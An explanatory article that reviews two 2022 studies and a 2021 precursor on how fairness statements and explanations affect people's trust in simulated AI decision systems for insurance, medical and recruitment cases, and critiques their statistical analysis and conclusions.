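# The 2022 experiment by Angerschmid, Zhou, Theuermann, Chen and Holzinger on fairness, explanation and trust in AI decisions

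## The question, the researchers and the 2021 experiment that came first

In 2022 the computer scientist Andreas Holzinger and four colleagues in Graz, Vienna and Sydney published two papers about software that recommends decisions about people, such as what someone should pay for health insurance. They asked whether users trust such a system more when it comes with an explanation, or with a statement about how fairly it treats men and women. In their data, explanations raised trust. A statement that the system treated the sexes unequally lowered trust, but a statement that it treated them equally did not detectably raise trust compared with showing no statement.

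*Fairness and Explanation in AI-Informed Decision Making* (Angerschmid, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) is the fuller account, a journal paper that covers an insurance scenario and a medical one and deals with perceived fairness as well as trust. *Effects of Fairness and Explanation on Trust in Ethical AI* (Angerschmid, Theuermann and colleagues, 2022), a shorter conference paper published two months later, covers only trust in the insurance scenario. Both papers are based on the answers of 25 university students.

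### Fairness, trust and explanation in one example

Suppose Anna is a loan officer whose bank uses software that recommends approving or refusing each application. In an experiment with people like Anna, *introduced fairness* is how fair the researchers make the software, or say it is. They might have it approve six in ten men and six in ten women, or just display a statement that it treats similar men and women alike. *Perceived fairness* is Anna's own judgment, which the researchers measure by asking how far she agrees that the software treats men and women fairly. She may miss a real gap in approval rates, or she may notice it and think it justified, for example because the men who applied that month had higher incomes.

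In this literature, trust is something Anna feels or believes. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) gives two standard definitions: the belief that an agent will help one reach one's goals in an uncertain and vulnerable position, and the willingness to accept that vulnerability. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) follows human-factors research in using "reliance" for what Anna then does, which is a choice about behaviour. Anna relies on the software when she refuses a loan because it recommended refusal. She might do that without much trust if her manager insists or the queue is long, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. The trust figures from 2021 and 2022 all measure trust as an attitude. In both years participants rated six statements adapted from the same published scale, and the 2022 list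 includes "I trust the system" and "I can depend on the system".

Anna may also want to know why the software recommends refusing a particular applicant. A *feature-importance explanation* would show her how much each input counted, perhaps that income mattered a lot, existing debts less and age hardly at all. An *example-based explanation* would compare the applicant with other people, perhaps one with similar finances whom the software also turned down and one with smaller debts whom it approved. The first kind doesn't show what would have changed the result, and with the second she would have to guess which differences between the cases mattered.

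### Who did what

Jianlong Zhou and Fang Chen, both of the University of Technology Sydney, conceived the 2022 study with Holzinger, according to the journal paper's contribution statement. The three also obtained the funding, part of which came from an Austrian Science Fund project on explainable AI. Alessa Angerschmid of the Medical University of Graz, the first author of both papers, analysed the data, and Kevin Theuermann of Graz University of Technology curated it. Everyone except Chen worked on the method.

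Holzinger's interest in explanation comes from medicine. In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) argued that human experts must still be able to understand and retrace clinical decisions, even if AI comes to play a huge part in them. Technical methods of explanation highlight the parts of a model that contributed to a result, without reference to how a doctor thinks about the case. Holzinger and his co-authors therefore distinguished explainability, a property of the system, from *causability*, a property of the person. They defined causability as the extent to which an explanation gives a person a specified level of causal understanding, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, in a particular context of use. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020) developed a ten-item questionnaire from this idea in *Measuring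 the Quality of Explanations*. The 2022 papers cite this work but report trust, which is different from understanding, since Anna could well trust the software more after an explanation that she had misunderstood.

### The recruitment experiment

The experiment that led to the 2022 study came from Sydney, and Holzinger took no part in it. In *Understanding Relations Between Perception of Fairness and Trust in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Zhou, Verma, Mittal and Chen (2021) invited 20 people, mainly university students in their twenties, to take part in an online experiment. Each participant played a recruiter choosing a shortlist with help from an "Automatic Recruiting Assistant", supposedly a machine-learning system trained on past hiring data. In fact, the researchers made up its shortlists. After two practice rounds, each participant completed 22 tasks in random order.

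From task to task the researchers varied the gap between the sexes, and they measured it by the *statistical parity difference*, or PD:

PD = | share of male applicants shortlisted − share of female applicants shortlisted |

A PD of 0 means equal rates, which the researchers counted as complete fairness. A PD of 1 means that the system shortlisted everyone of one sex and nobody of the other. High numbers therefore stand for low fairness. The tasks covered eleven levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with two tasks at each level. In one of them the system shortlisted 7 of 10 men and 1 of 5 women. The rates are 0.7 and 0.2, so PD = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Here is that task with four others from the published list:

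| Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | PD | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 | neither |
| 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.2 | women |
| 7 of 10 | 1 of 5 | 0.5 | men |
| 1 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 0.7 | women |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 1.0 | men |

The last column is an addition that shows the direction of the bias, which the measure leaves out. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the description of a software toolkit that Zhou and colleagues cite for the measure, defines the difference as the rate of the unprivileged group minus the rate of the privileged one, so it can be negative. With women as the unprivileged group, the middle row would be −0.5 and the row below it +0.7. Zhou and colleagues took the absolute value, which *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of the field, allows when the direction of the bias is of no interest. Direction may have mattered here, because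 six of the eleven tasks on the published list favour men and four favour women, and a participant might well object more to one than to the other. Zhou and colleagues did not report the ratings separately by direction.

Statistical parity also leaves out other factors that might bear on a decision. According to *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), it suits situations in which no other consideration is relevant, and an employer can satisfy it by choosing men carefully and women at random until the rates match. Unequal rates can also have an acceptable reason. In *Towards Explainability for AI Fairness*, a review chapter, Zhou, Chen and Holzinger give the example of a dataset in which men earn more per year than women on average but also work more hours per week, which can make the gap acceptable. The participants in the 2021 experiment had no such reasons to weigh. The researchers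 assumed that the assistant's accuracy was constant and describe no information about the applicants' qualifications, so participants had little except the two rates by which to judge its fairness. This made some agreement between introduced and perceived fairness almost inevitable.

After each task, the participants answered seven questions on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first was whether "overall, female and male applicants are treated fairly" by the assistant, and the other six measured trust. This order may have affected the trust ratings, because someone who had just rated the assistant as unfair might hesitate to say they trusted it, if only to be consistent.

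Before the analysis, the researchers rescaled each participant's ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. If a participant's trust scores ran from 2 to 4, a score of 3 became (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.5. This adjusts for some participants rating more generously than others. It also exaggerates small differences, since scores that ran only from 3.0 to 3.5 are stretched to fill the same scale, and it removes information about how much participants trusted the assistant in absolute terms.

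### Reading an F test and a p-value

Most of the results in both this experiment and the later one are given as F tests, which come from a procedure called analysis of variance. The F ratio, as OpenStax's *The F Distribution and the F Ratio* explains, compares two estimates of how much the ratings vary. One comes from the differences between the group averages (here, average trust at each of the eleven levels of PD), and the other from the scatter of ratings within each group. If fairness made no difference to trust, the two estimates should be about equal and F should be near 1. A large F means that the averages are further apart than the scatter would predict. As Emory University's *Analysis of Variance (One-way ANOVA)* notes, this shows that at least one average differs from the others but not which one, so researchers then compare individual pairs.

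The p-value attached to an F ratio is the probability of getting a ratio at least that large if there were no real difference and every other assumption behind the test held. This is the definition given by Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. With p = 0.03, a ratio at least that large would turn up in about three of a hundred repetitions if fairness had no effect on trust. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that there is no effect, and a small p-value does not mean that an effect is large or important. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found misreadings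 of p-values in every group.

### What the participants answered

Perceived fairness (F(10, 429) = 29.872) and trust (F(10, 429) = 11.550) both fell as the gap between men and women grew. The numbers in brackets after each F are the degrees of freedom. The 10 is the eleven levels minus one, and the 429 is the 440 ratings (20 people times 22 tasks) minus eleven. The calculation therefore treats 22 answers from one student as though they came from 22 students. Zhou and colleagues give both p-values as "p < .000", which is impossible, presumably because the software rounded a very small number to zero.

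By a rough calculation from these ratios in the researchers' own analysis, the level of PD accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in the rescaled fairness ratings and about 21 percent of the variation in trust. Both effects are substantial. Trust depended less on PD than the fairness ratings did, as one would expect if people also trust or distrust a system for reasons unrelated to its treatment of men and women.

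The pairwise comparisons show that participants were fairly insensitive to small gaps. Their fairness ratings did not differ significantly between PD levels of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, though all three were well above the ratings from 0.4 upwards. Trust did not differ significantly anywhere between 0 and 0.3. The researchers concluded that people react more to changes among high levels of fairness than among low ones. The fairness ratings give this some support, since they dropped significantly between 0 and 0.3 but not between 0.7 and 1.0. The trust ratings do not support it at high levels of fairness, where they barely changed.

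Zhou and colleagues then merged the eleven levels into three groups (PD up to 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.7, and from 0.8) and found that both perceived fairness and trust fell significantly from each group to the next. But they chose these boundaries after seeing the pattern in the fairness ratings. Greenland and colleagues warn that p-values are calculated on the assumption, among many others, that intermediate results did not influence which analyses were presented. The trend is so strong that other boundaries would probably have led to the same general conclusion, but the grouped p-values add little to the ungrouped ones.

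### The advice to display high fairness

The researchers suggested that designers could estimate trust from perceived fairness when trust is hard to measure. This goes beyond their analysis, which relates trust and perceived fairness each to PD but not directly to each other. They also advised designers to display a high level of fairness, "instead of the low level", in the user interface to increase trust, and they listed the "manipulation of human perception of fairness" among the implications of their findings. People disagree about whether designers should try to increase trust at all.

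Even for someone who does want more trust, the experiment cannot support the advice, because all 22 tasks included fairness information. Suppose that average trust on the rescaled measure was 0.7 when the assistant treated men and women equally and 0.3 when it was completely one-sided (the figures are invented). If the same people would have given 0.7 to an assistant whose fairness they knew nothing about, then information about equal treatment did not raise trust, information about unequal treatment lowered it, and a company would gain nothing by displaying its good record. If they would instead have given the unknown assistant 0.3, the whole difference would come from equal treatment raising trust, and the advice would be sound. The F ratio is the same in both cases, so the researchers needed some tasks without fairness information to distinguish them.

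Zhou and colleagues proposed adding explanations next. The 2022 experiment did so and also included tasks without any fairness statement.

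## The 2022 experiment and its main results

Participants in the 2022 experiment opened a link and worked through a series of invented cases, each with a decision recommended by a simulated AI system. In the insurance cases, participants first read a description of a customer and then saw the monthly premium the system proposed, which was based on age, gender, physical activity, drinking and smoking. As an illustration, the customer might be a 45-year-old man who smokes, drinks occasionally and rarely exercises, and the premium might be 310 euros.

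In some tasks the participant also read one of two fairness statements. One was that men and women with similar profiles had received different rates ("male customers pay 30 Euros more than female customers"). The other was that "male and female having a similar personal profile were treated similarly". The remaining tasks had no fairness statement.

Some tasks also included an explanation of the premium, and others did not. A feature-importance explanation might show that smoking had counted far more than exercise. An example-based explanation showed other customers, some similar to this one and some contrasting. The participant then accepted or rejected the system's decision and answered ten questions about it.

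The medical cases followed the same steps. The system recommended either immediate treatment or waiting for the next free appointment, based on the patient's gender, age, past medical expenses and illnesses in the family. Angerschmid and colleagues included past expenses because a 2019 study of racial bias by Obermeyer and colleagues had shown that a real healthcare algorithm used them as a stand-in for how ill a patient was. The journal paper quotes the low-fairness statement only for insurance, so it is unclear how the experiment described unequal treatment of patients to participants.

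### The 18 tasks and the 25 students

Each participant saw every combination of the three explanation conditions (none, feature importance, examples) and the three fairness conditions (none, low, high) in both scenarios. These 18 tasks (3 × 3 × 2) came in random order after two practice tasks. The 25 participants gave 450 sets of answers, 150 for each fairness condition and 150 for each explanation condition. The 150 sets for each fairness condition were split evenly among the three explanation conditions, 50 each, so an average difference between the fairness conditions can't be due to one of them having had more explanations.

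The 25 participants, 10 of them women, were university students with an average age of 26. The researchers recruited them through emails and social media posts and ran the experiment online because of the pandemic. A peer reviewer of the journal paper asked how they had selected the sample. Angerschmid and colleagues replied that they had reorganised the methods section and added detail on how they conducted the experiment, but the published version does not state what the students were studying or how many people received the invitation.

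"Low fairness" meant something different in 2022 than in the 2021 recruitment experiment. In 2021, participants had to judge the gap between the sexes from the shortlisting figures, while in 2022 they read whether there was one. The researchers describe the low level as decisions "completely biased toward one gender", but a surcharge of 30 euros is milder than shortlisting every man and no woman, and how serious it seems depends on the size of the premium. The direction of the bias is also fixed, since the quoted statement puts men at a disadvantage.

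### What the participants rated

Six of the ten questions measured trust. Participants rated how far they agreed that the system was a competent performer, that they trusted it, that they had confidence in its advice and that they could depend on it. The last two items were about relying on it to behave consistently and to do its best every time. A system that always charges men 30 euros more is consistent, so someone who objected to the surcharge could still agree with some of these items. The tests use one trust score per task, so the researchers must have combined the six answers, presumably by averaging them, though neither paper describes how they did this.

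One question measured perceived fairness. The researchers took its wording from the question Zhou and colleagues had used for job applicants and changed only the name of the system. They kept the word "applicants" even though half the cases were now about patients.

Participants gave all their answers on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The 2021 scale had five points, with a neutral one in the middle. Without that neutral option, a participant with no opinion about a system's fairness had to lean one way or the other, which matters most in the tasks where no statement gave them a basis for judging it. The researchers then rescaled each person's scores as in 2021.

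The remaining three questions were presumably about satisfaction, the other measure listed in the journal paper. The paper doesn't report results for them or how often participants accepted the system's decisions, although they had to accept or reject one in every task. Those 450 choices would have shown whether people who said they trusted the system more also accepted its decisions more often.

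### Two papers, one experiment

The conference paper describes nine insurance tasks and reads like a complete study, but it almost certainly reports the insurance half of the journal paper's data. This is an inference, because neither paper cites the other. The main evidence is that the conference paper and the insurance scenario in the journal paper have the same F ratios, F(2, 222) = 8.446 for the effect of fairness statements on trust and F(2, 222) = 11.226 for the effect of explanations. Five comparisons between individual conditions also agree to the third decimal place. Two separate groups of 25 students would practically never produce such a match.

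The two papers' descriptions of the experiment also match. Both describe 25 university students, 10 of them women, with an average age of 26, who answered ten questions after each task. Both also rescale each participant's trust scores using the lowest and highest score in "all of his/her tasks". If the researchers had rescaled over nine tasks for one paper and 18 for the other, the F ratios would most likely have differed slightly, so they seem to have used the same rescaled scores for both.

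The conference paper lists perceived fairness as a subject for future work, although the journal paper had reported results on it two months earlier. Perhaps the researchers wrote the conference paper first. The journal took only a month to accept the other paper, from 14 May to 14 June 2022, so it could easily have been published first even if it was written later. Both papers draw on the same group of 25 students, so neither independently confirms the other.

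### The main results

The table gives the journal paper's results for both scenarios combined. Each F ratio covers all three conditions, while each t-value compares two of them. A t-value is the difference between two averages divided by the standard error of that difference, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. With this many ratings, a single comparison is statistically significant at a t of about 2, but the researchers used a somewhat higher threshold because they made three comparisons.

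| Comparison | Trust | Perceived fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness statements, all three conditions | F = 14.300 | F = 31.435 |
| High fairness against low | t = 5.428 (0.63) | t = 7.774 (0.90) |
| No statement against low | t = 3.289 (0.38) | t = 5.477 (0.63) |
| High fairness against no statement | t = 1.953 (0.23), not significant | t = 2.281 (0.26), borderline |
| Explanations, all three conditions | F = 17.325 | F = 10.508 |
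| Feature importance against none | t = 5.656 (0.65) | t = 4.167 (0.48) |
| Examples against none | t = 4.080 (0.47) | t = 3.701 (0.43) |
| Feature importance against examples | t = 1.619 (0.19), not significant | t = 0.544 (0.06), not significant |

The condition named first in each row had the higher average, except in the last row for perceived fairness, where the two kinds of explanation had nearly equal averages.

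The figures in brackets are effect sizes, which the researchers did not report. They come from a rough calculation on the published t-values, and like the researchers' own tests it treats all 450 ratings as independent, as if 450 different people had each rated one task. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the formula for comparing two separate groups:

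d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of ratings in the two conditions, 150 each, so the formula multiplies every t-value by about 0.115. The result, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely ratings scatter. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are commonly called small, medium and large, though Lakens warns that these benchmarks are arbitrary and that a small effect can have large consequences.

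The effect size d is easier to interpret when converted to the chance that a random rating from one condition is higher than a random rating from another, where 50% means no difference. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a trust rating from a task with a feature-importance explanation would be higher than one from a task without an explanation about 68% of the time. For a high-fairness statement compared with no statement, the figure is about 56%.

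### How much of the variation the statements and explanations account for

The F ratios can also be turned into shares of the total variation in the ratings. An unrelated eye-tracking study, *Impact of AI-generated characters on visual attention and prefrontal cognitive responses*, uses the standard formula, in which df₁ and df₂ are the two degrees of freedom:

share = (F × df₁) / (F × df₁ + df₂)

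For the effect of fairness statements on trust, F(2, 447) = 14.300, so fairness statements account for 28.6 / (28.6 + 447) = 0.06, or about 6 percent, of the variation in trust. They account for about 12 percent of the variation in perceived fairness. Explanations account for about 7 percent of the variation in trust and about 4.5 percent of the variation in perceived fairness. These rough figures again treat the ratings as independent.

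The journal paper gives the second degrees of freedom for perceived fairness as 147, which looks like a misprint. It would imply 150 ratings in all, but the paper's other tests on the same question imply 450. The share for fairness statements is 12 percent when calculated from 450 ratings, but would be 30 percent with 147 in the formula.

Together, the statements and explanations, which the researchers varied on purpose, account for about 13 percent of the variation in trust. The rest comes from other differences between ratings, such as the invented cases, the scenarios and the participants. The effects of the statements and explanations could still matter in practice.

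The corresponding shares in the 2021 experiment were much larger, but comparing them directly would be misleading because the 2021 tasks went as far as complete one-sidedness. In both years, fairness explained about half as much of the variation in trust as in perceived fairness.

Explanations show the reverse pattern, accounting for a larger share of trust than of perceived fairness. It is less obvious why they affect perceived fairness at all, since most of what they show is unrelated to gender. Even in tasks with a low-fairness statement, where participants had just read that the system was unfair, trust (t = 2.814) and perceived fairness (t = 2.478) were significantly higher with a feature-importance explanation than with none. Examples made no significant difference in those tasks.

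One possible reason is that the explanation showed that gender had little influence compared with age or smoking, which would reasonably make the system seem somewhat fairer. Another is that any explanation, whatever its content, makes a system look careful and open. Angerschmid and colleagues did not include an empty or irrelevant explanation for comparison, so their data fit both accounts.

### Showing a good record against showing nothing

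Some tasks had no fairness statement, a comparison that Zhou and colleagues lacked in 2021 when they advised designers to display high fairness. Average trust in these tasks was about three-fifths of the way up from the low-fairness average to the high-fairness average. So most of the difference that a 2021-style comparison would have found comes from statements of low fairness reducing trust, and at most two-fifths comes from statements of high fairness raising it.

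Trust was higher with a high-fairness statement than with no statement, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). Angerschmid and colleagues conclude that fairness affected trust only when it was low, but a result this close to the threshold is weak evidence that there was no effect. By the same rough calculation as before, the data are compatible with a rise of anywhere from zero to about 0.45 standard deviations. The top of that range is larger than the fall of 0.38 measured for a low-fairness statement. The gap between that fall and the measured rise of 0.23 could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that low-fairness statements affect trust more than high-fairness ones. The safer reading is that a statement of unfairness lowered trust and a statement of fairness may have raised it a little.

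The ratings of perceived fairness suggest why a statement of high fairness might add so little. Participants who saw no statement gave ratings much closer to those in the high-fairness condition than to those in the low-fairness condition. They seem to have more or less assumed that the system treated men and women alike, which left little for a confirming statement to change. The researchers did count the small rise in perceived fairness as significant, but only after relaxing their threshold for that comparison.

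For a designer who only wants to increase trust, the 2022 results favour explanations over displaying good fairness figures, as the 2021 paper recommended. Both kinds of explanation had a statistically significant effect, each raising trust about twice as much as the high-fairness statement did, or more. The results also imply that if a company's system overcharges men, users will trust it more when the company doesn't disclose this than when it does.

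Angerschmid and colleagues do not discuss that implication. They suggest that designers can adjust the type of explanation and "the level of fairness statement" in the interface to maximise trust and perceived fairness. A designer can replace examples with feature importance without changing the system, but can truthfully state a different level of fairness only by changing how the system treats people.

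## How far the design and the statistics support the conclusions

The experiment was well suited to testing whether statements and explanations change trust. The researchers decided which tasks included which statement and explanation, so a difference in trust between conditions can't arise because, for example, more trusting people chose to read explanations. Every participant saw every combination, so each person's trust could be compared across conditions. Random task order kept practice or boredom from favouring one condition, and the tasks without a statement or an explanation provided the baseline that the 2021 experiment lacked. The problems are mostly in the analysis and in some conclusions that go beyond what the tests support.

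### 450 ratings from 25 people

The published tests treat the 25 students' 450 ratings as independent. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this inflating the units of analysis. If a study is about people in general, its sample size is the number of people, however many answers each one gives. The mistake is not rare. *The relationship between quality of research and citation frequency*, a survey of four psychiatry journals, reports that 26 articles (5.8 percent) used the wrong method for repeated measurements.

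A test on 450 separate ratings ignores which ratings belong to the same person, so it can't distinguish a small change in most students from a large change in a few. Suppose, for example, that a low-fairness statement lowers trust by 0.1 on average, on the rescaled scale from 0 to 1. If all 25 students lowered their trust by between 0.05 and 0.15, another 25 would very likely respond similarly, and a test on the 25 individual changes would give a t-value of at least 10. But the same average could come from five students who feel strongly about sex discrimination and lowered their trust by 0.5, while the other 20 didn't react. The next group might include only one such student. The t-value would then be about 2.4 for the original 25 students, below the 2.6 or so that the researchers' own threshold requires for a group of that size.

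The test should therefore compare the average effect with how much the effect varies from person to person. McFarquhar (2019) derives this rule in *Modeling Group-Level Repeated Measurements of Neuroimaging Data* for experiments in which each person goes through several sets of conditions. With three fairness conditions and 25 people, that variation has (3 − 1) × (25 − 1) = 48 degrees of freedom. The researchers should have reported F(2, 48) instead of F(2, 447).

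The correct F ratios would not necessarily be smaller. In *Partitioning for Enhanced Statistical Power and Noise Reduction*, Strale (2024) ran an ordinary test and a repeated-measures test on the same simulated data, three scores for each of 12 people. The ordinary test gave F(2, 33) = 4.284 and the repeated-measures test gave F(2, 22) = 12.305. Some people in the simulation scored consistently higher than others, and the ordinary test counts those differences as noise, which hides the effect.

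Ignoring differences in how individuals respond can also produce false positives. Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power*, simulated experiments in which the average effect was zero but individual effects varied. Tests that ignored this variation found a significant effect in roughly 20 to 50 percent of cases, instead of the intended 5 percent. The students in the 2022 experiment probably differed both in their general level of trust and in how they reacted to the conditions. Only the raw ratings would show which difference mattered more, and the journal paper's data availability statement reads only "Not applicable".

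The published t-values can be used to check roughly how robust the main results are. The difference in trust between high- and low-fairness statements would lose significance in a correct test only if reactions varied so widely that more than a quarter of the students trusted the system more with the low-fairness statement, assuming reactions followed a bell curve. For the smaller difference between no statement and a low-fairness statement, the same calculation gives about a fifth. Both seem unlikely, so the main results on trust probably stand. Results with p-values near the threshold may or may not remain significant in a correct test.

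Angerschmid and colleagues could have analysed their data correctly with a multilevel model, which separates the variation between people from the variation within them. Aarts and colleagues recommend at least ten people with five ratings each per condition for such a model, and Angerschmid and colleagues had 25 people with six ratings each per condition.

### Two raters with the same range

Before running the tests, the researchers rescaled each person's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. If one participant, Ben, had trust scores from 2.8 to 3.0 and another, Carla, had scores from 1 to 4, both sets would run from 0 to 1 after rescaling.

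| Rescaled score | Ben's original score | Carla's original score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.88 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

On the questionnaire, 2 means "disagree" and 3 means "agree". At a rescaled score of 0.4, Ben is close to agreeing that he trusts the system and Carla is close to disagreeing. An average of 0.4 in the low-fairness tasks could therefore mean that participants distrusted the system, or that they trusted it almost as much as before. Ben's whole range is also tiny. If the trust score is the average of six answers, moving one answer by one step changes it by 0.17. The analysis gives that one-step change in Ben's answers as much weight as Carla's change from complete distrust to complete trust.

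Angerschmid and colleagues report only rescaled scores, so readers can't check whether the results depend on the rescaling. *On being better than average in values*, a study of how people rate their own values, gives results for both raw scores and scores with each person's average subtracted, and the two largely agree. Some scholars recommend this related adjustment to correct for differences in response style, while critics object that it turns absolute ratings into relative ones. In *A word on standardization in longitudinal studies: don't*, Moeller (2015) advises against standardizing scores in studies that follow people over time.

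Rescaling doesn't solve the problem of repeated ratings either. After rescaling, Ben and Carla have the same lowest and highest scores, but he might still rate most tasks near the top of his range while she rates most near the bottom of hers.

### A threshold that moved

Making three comparisons raises the probability that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by chance, so the researchers used a Bonferroni correction, dividing 0.05 by three and requiring a p-value below 0.017. By that standard, a high-fairness statement did not significantly raise perceived fairness compared with no statement (t = 2.281, p = 0.023), and Angerschmid and colleagues first describe the result that way in the journal paper. They then argue that only two of the three conditions contain any fairness information, divide 0.05 by two instead, and call the same result significant at the new threshold of 0.025.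 In the abstract they write, without qualification, that high levels of introduced fairness increased perceptions of fairness.

Correcting for two comparisons would be reasonable if the researchers had planned only to compare each kind of statement with no statement. *Biostatistics as a Tool for Medical Research* gives Dunnett's test for comparing several conditions with a control. But the researchers also compared high fairness with low, which makes three comparisons, and they introduced the looser threshold only where a result had missed the stricter one. They did this again for trust in the tasks with feature-importance explanations, where comparing no statement with low fairness gave p = 0.022.

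The rise in perceived fairness might still be real. It appeared in both scenarios and with both kinds of explanation, though it was not significant in any of these four smaller analyses. The evidence is suggestive, but the abstract's wording is too strong.

In the insurance scenario, trust was higher with feature-importance explanations than with examples (t = 2.329, p = 0.021). In the conference paper, Angerschmid and colleagues call this difference not significant and conclude that the two kinds of explanation did not differ. In the journal paper, they call the same result significant and use it as evidence that explanations worked slightly differently in the two scenarios.

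The number of tests makes such borderline results hard to interpret. The journal paper contains 28 F tests and 56 pairwise comparisons, but the correction covers only three comparisons at a time. The experiment has a 2 × 3 × 3 design (scenarios, explanations and fairness statements). Makin and Orban de Xivry put the chance of at least one significant main effect or interaction in a 2 × 3 × 3 design at 30 percent even when nothing has any effect. The p-values for the main effects of statements and explanations are far too small to be explained this way, but an isolated p-value of 0.02 could be a false positive.

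### Did the scenario make a difference?

Angerschmid and colleagues also write in the abstract that "application scenarios influenced trust and perceptions of fairness", but their tests don't show this. Neither average trust (p = 0.133) nor average perceived fairness (p = 0.442) differed significantly between the insurance and medical cases.

The scenario could still have changed how well statements or explanations worked, which is called an interaction. For example, explanations might have raised trust a lot in decisions about patients but hardly at all in decisions about insurance customers. The researchers tested four interactions with the scenario and two between statements and explanations. None of the six was significant, with p-values from 0.277 to 0.896.

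The claim comes from testing each scenario separately and comparing the results. Examples raised perceived fairness significantly in the medical scenario (t = 3.450) but not in the insurance scenario (t = 1.751), and the researchers took this as a difference between the scenarios. Gelman and Stern (2006) explain this mistake in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. When one effect is significant and another is not, the difference between them is often not statistically significant, so researchers have to test it directly.

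The difference between two equally precise estimates can be tested roughly, because its standard error is √2 times the standard error of each one, as the blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) explains. Here that gives (3.450 − 1.751) / √2 = 1.20, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.23. The preference for feature importance over examples, with t = 2.329 for insurance and t = 0.000 for medicine, gives 1.65 and a p-value of about 0.10. Neither result is good evidence that the scenario mattered. The same blog post shows that even results with p = 0.2 and p = 0.005 can be statistically indistinguishable.

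Trust fell after a low-fairness statement, compared with no statement, and the fall was significant for insurance (p = 0.016) but not for medicine (p = 0.086), although the effect sizes were similar, at about 0.40 and 0.36. Part of the gap between the p-values comes from how they were reported. The medical t-value of 2.211 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.029, and the printed figure is three times that, presumably because the researchers applied the Bonferroni correction to the p-value there and to the threshold elsewhere. In this case they rightly concluded that the scenarios were similar.

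Angerschmid and colleagues even reach opposite conclusions about the same students in their two papers. In the conference paper, they conclude that fairness statements made no difference to trust when participants also saw a feature-importance explanation (F(2, 72) = 2.353, p = 0.102). In the journal paper, they conclude that low-fairness statements did reduce trust in that case (F(2, 147) = 4.676, p = 0.011). Fairness statements account for about 6 percent of the variation in both analyses. The journal paper adds the medical tasks, which doubles the number of ratings, enough to make an effect of the same size significant.

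### When a result just misses significance

The conclusion that fairness affected trust only when fairness was low depends on treating a result just short of significance (p = 0.052) as no effect. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against this inference, since a non-significant result can also mean that the experiment was too insensitive to detect an effect.

The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. If a high-fairness statement really raises trust by 0.23 standard deviations, the rise the researchers measured, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference at the 0.017 threshold only about one time in three, even if all 450 ratings were independent. To show that the statement has no effect that matters, the researchers would have had to choose the smallest rise that would matter and show that the data rule out a rise that large. If they had chosen 0.2 standard deviations,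 the data would not have ruled it out, since they are compatible with a rise of up to about 0.45.

Judging from the published figures, the effect of a high-fairness statement on trust may also depend on whether participants see an explanation. In tasks with an explanation, the statement raised trust by only about 0.1 standard deviations compared with no statement. Neither paper reports this comparison for tasks without an explanation, but the rise there must have been between 0.4 and 0.5, as estimated from the overall result and the results for the two kinds of explanation. Perhaps a statement of fairness reassures people mainly when they have no other information to judge by. The difference could equally be due to chance, since the test for an interaction between statements and explanations was not significant (p = 0.296). The researchers could use their ratings to calculate the effect more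 exactly, which would be useful to a company that displays a fairness statement without an explanation.

### What participants read and answered

The results on perceived fairness are less informative than their large effect sizes suggest. In high-fairness tasks, participants read that similar men and women "were treated similarly" and then rated whether "female and male applicants are treated fairly". An attentive participant could answer by repeating what they had just read. The difference between high and low fairness shows mainly that participants read the statements and believed them, or at least answered as if they did. The effect of explanations on perceived fairness doesn't have this weakness, because the explanations did not contain the answer.

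One drawback of showing every participant all the conditions is carryover, in which an earlier condition affects how people respond to a later one. Strale mentions this as a limitation of repeated-measures designs. Two-thirds of the tasks had a fairness statement, so most participants would soon have noticed that the researchers were interested in the treatment of men and women. On tasks without a statement, they may then have wondered about fairness in a way that an ordinary user who had never seen one would not. Random order spreads this influence across the tasks but doesn't remove it. Giving each group of participants only one kind of statement would avoid the problem but would require many more people.

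The quoted insurance statement disadvantaged only men, so the results may not apply to systems that disadvantage women. The researchers also don't report whether the ten women reacted differently from the other participants. The participants were students, not the people who would use these systems. Angerschmid and colleagues describe treatment decisions as high-stakes and say they require a physician to evaluate the patient's data comprehensively, but the students' decisions couldn't harm a patient and, as far as the papers show, the students had no medical training.

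### What the reviewers raised

The journal published the four reviewers' comments on the paper, along with the replies. One reviewer called the method standard and "as well-executed as possible" under pandemic conditions, described the paper as professional-quality research and supported publication. The other three wanted changes, mostly to the presentation. One found the paper hard to follow and not yet ready to publish. Another criticised the writing and the lettering in the figures, and asked for a comparison with related work. Angerschmid and colleagues replied that they had added one. In the published discussion, it is a short paragraph citing one earlier study.

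The reviewer who asked about the sample also wanted more on gender discrimination, which the researchers left for future work. This reviewer approved the revised version, and the published record contains no second report from the other three. None of the four commented on the repeated ratings, the rescaling, the change of threshold or the claim about scenarios.

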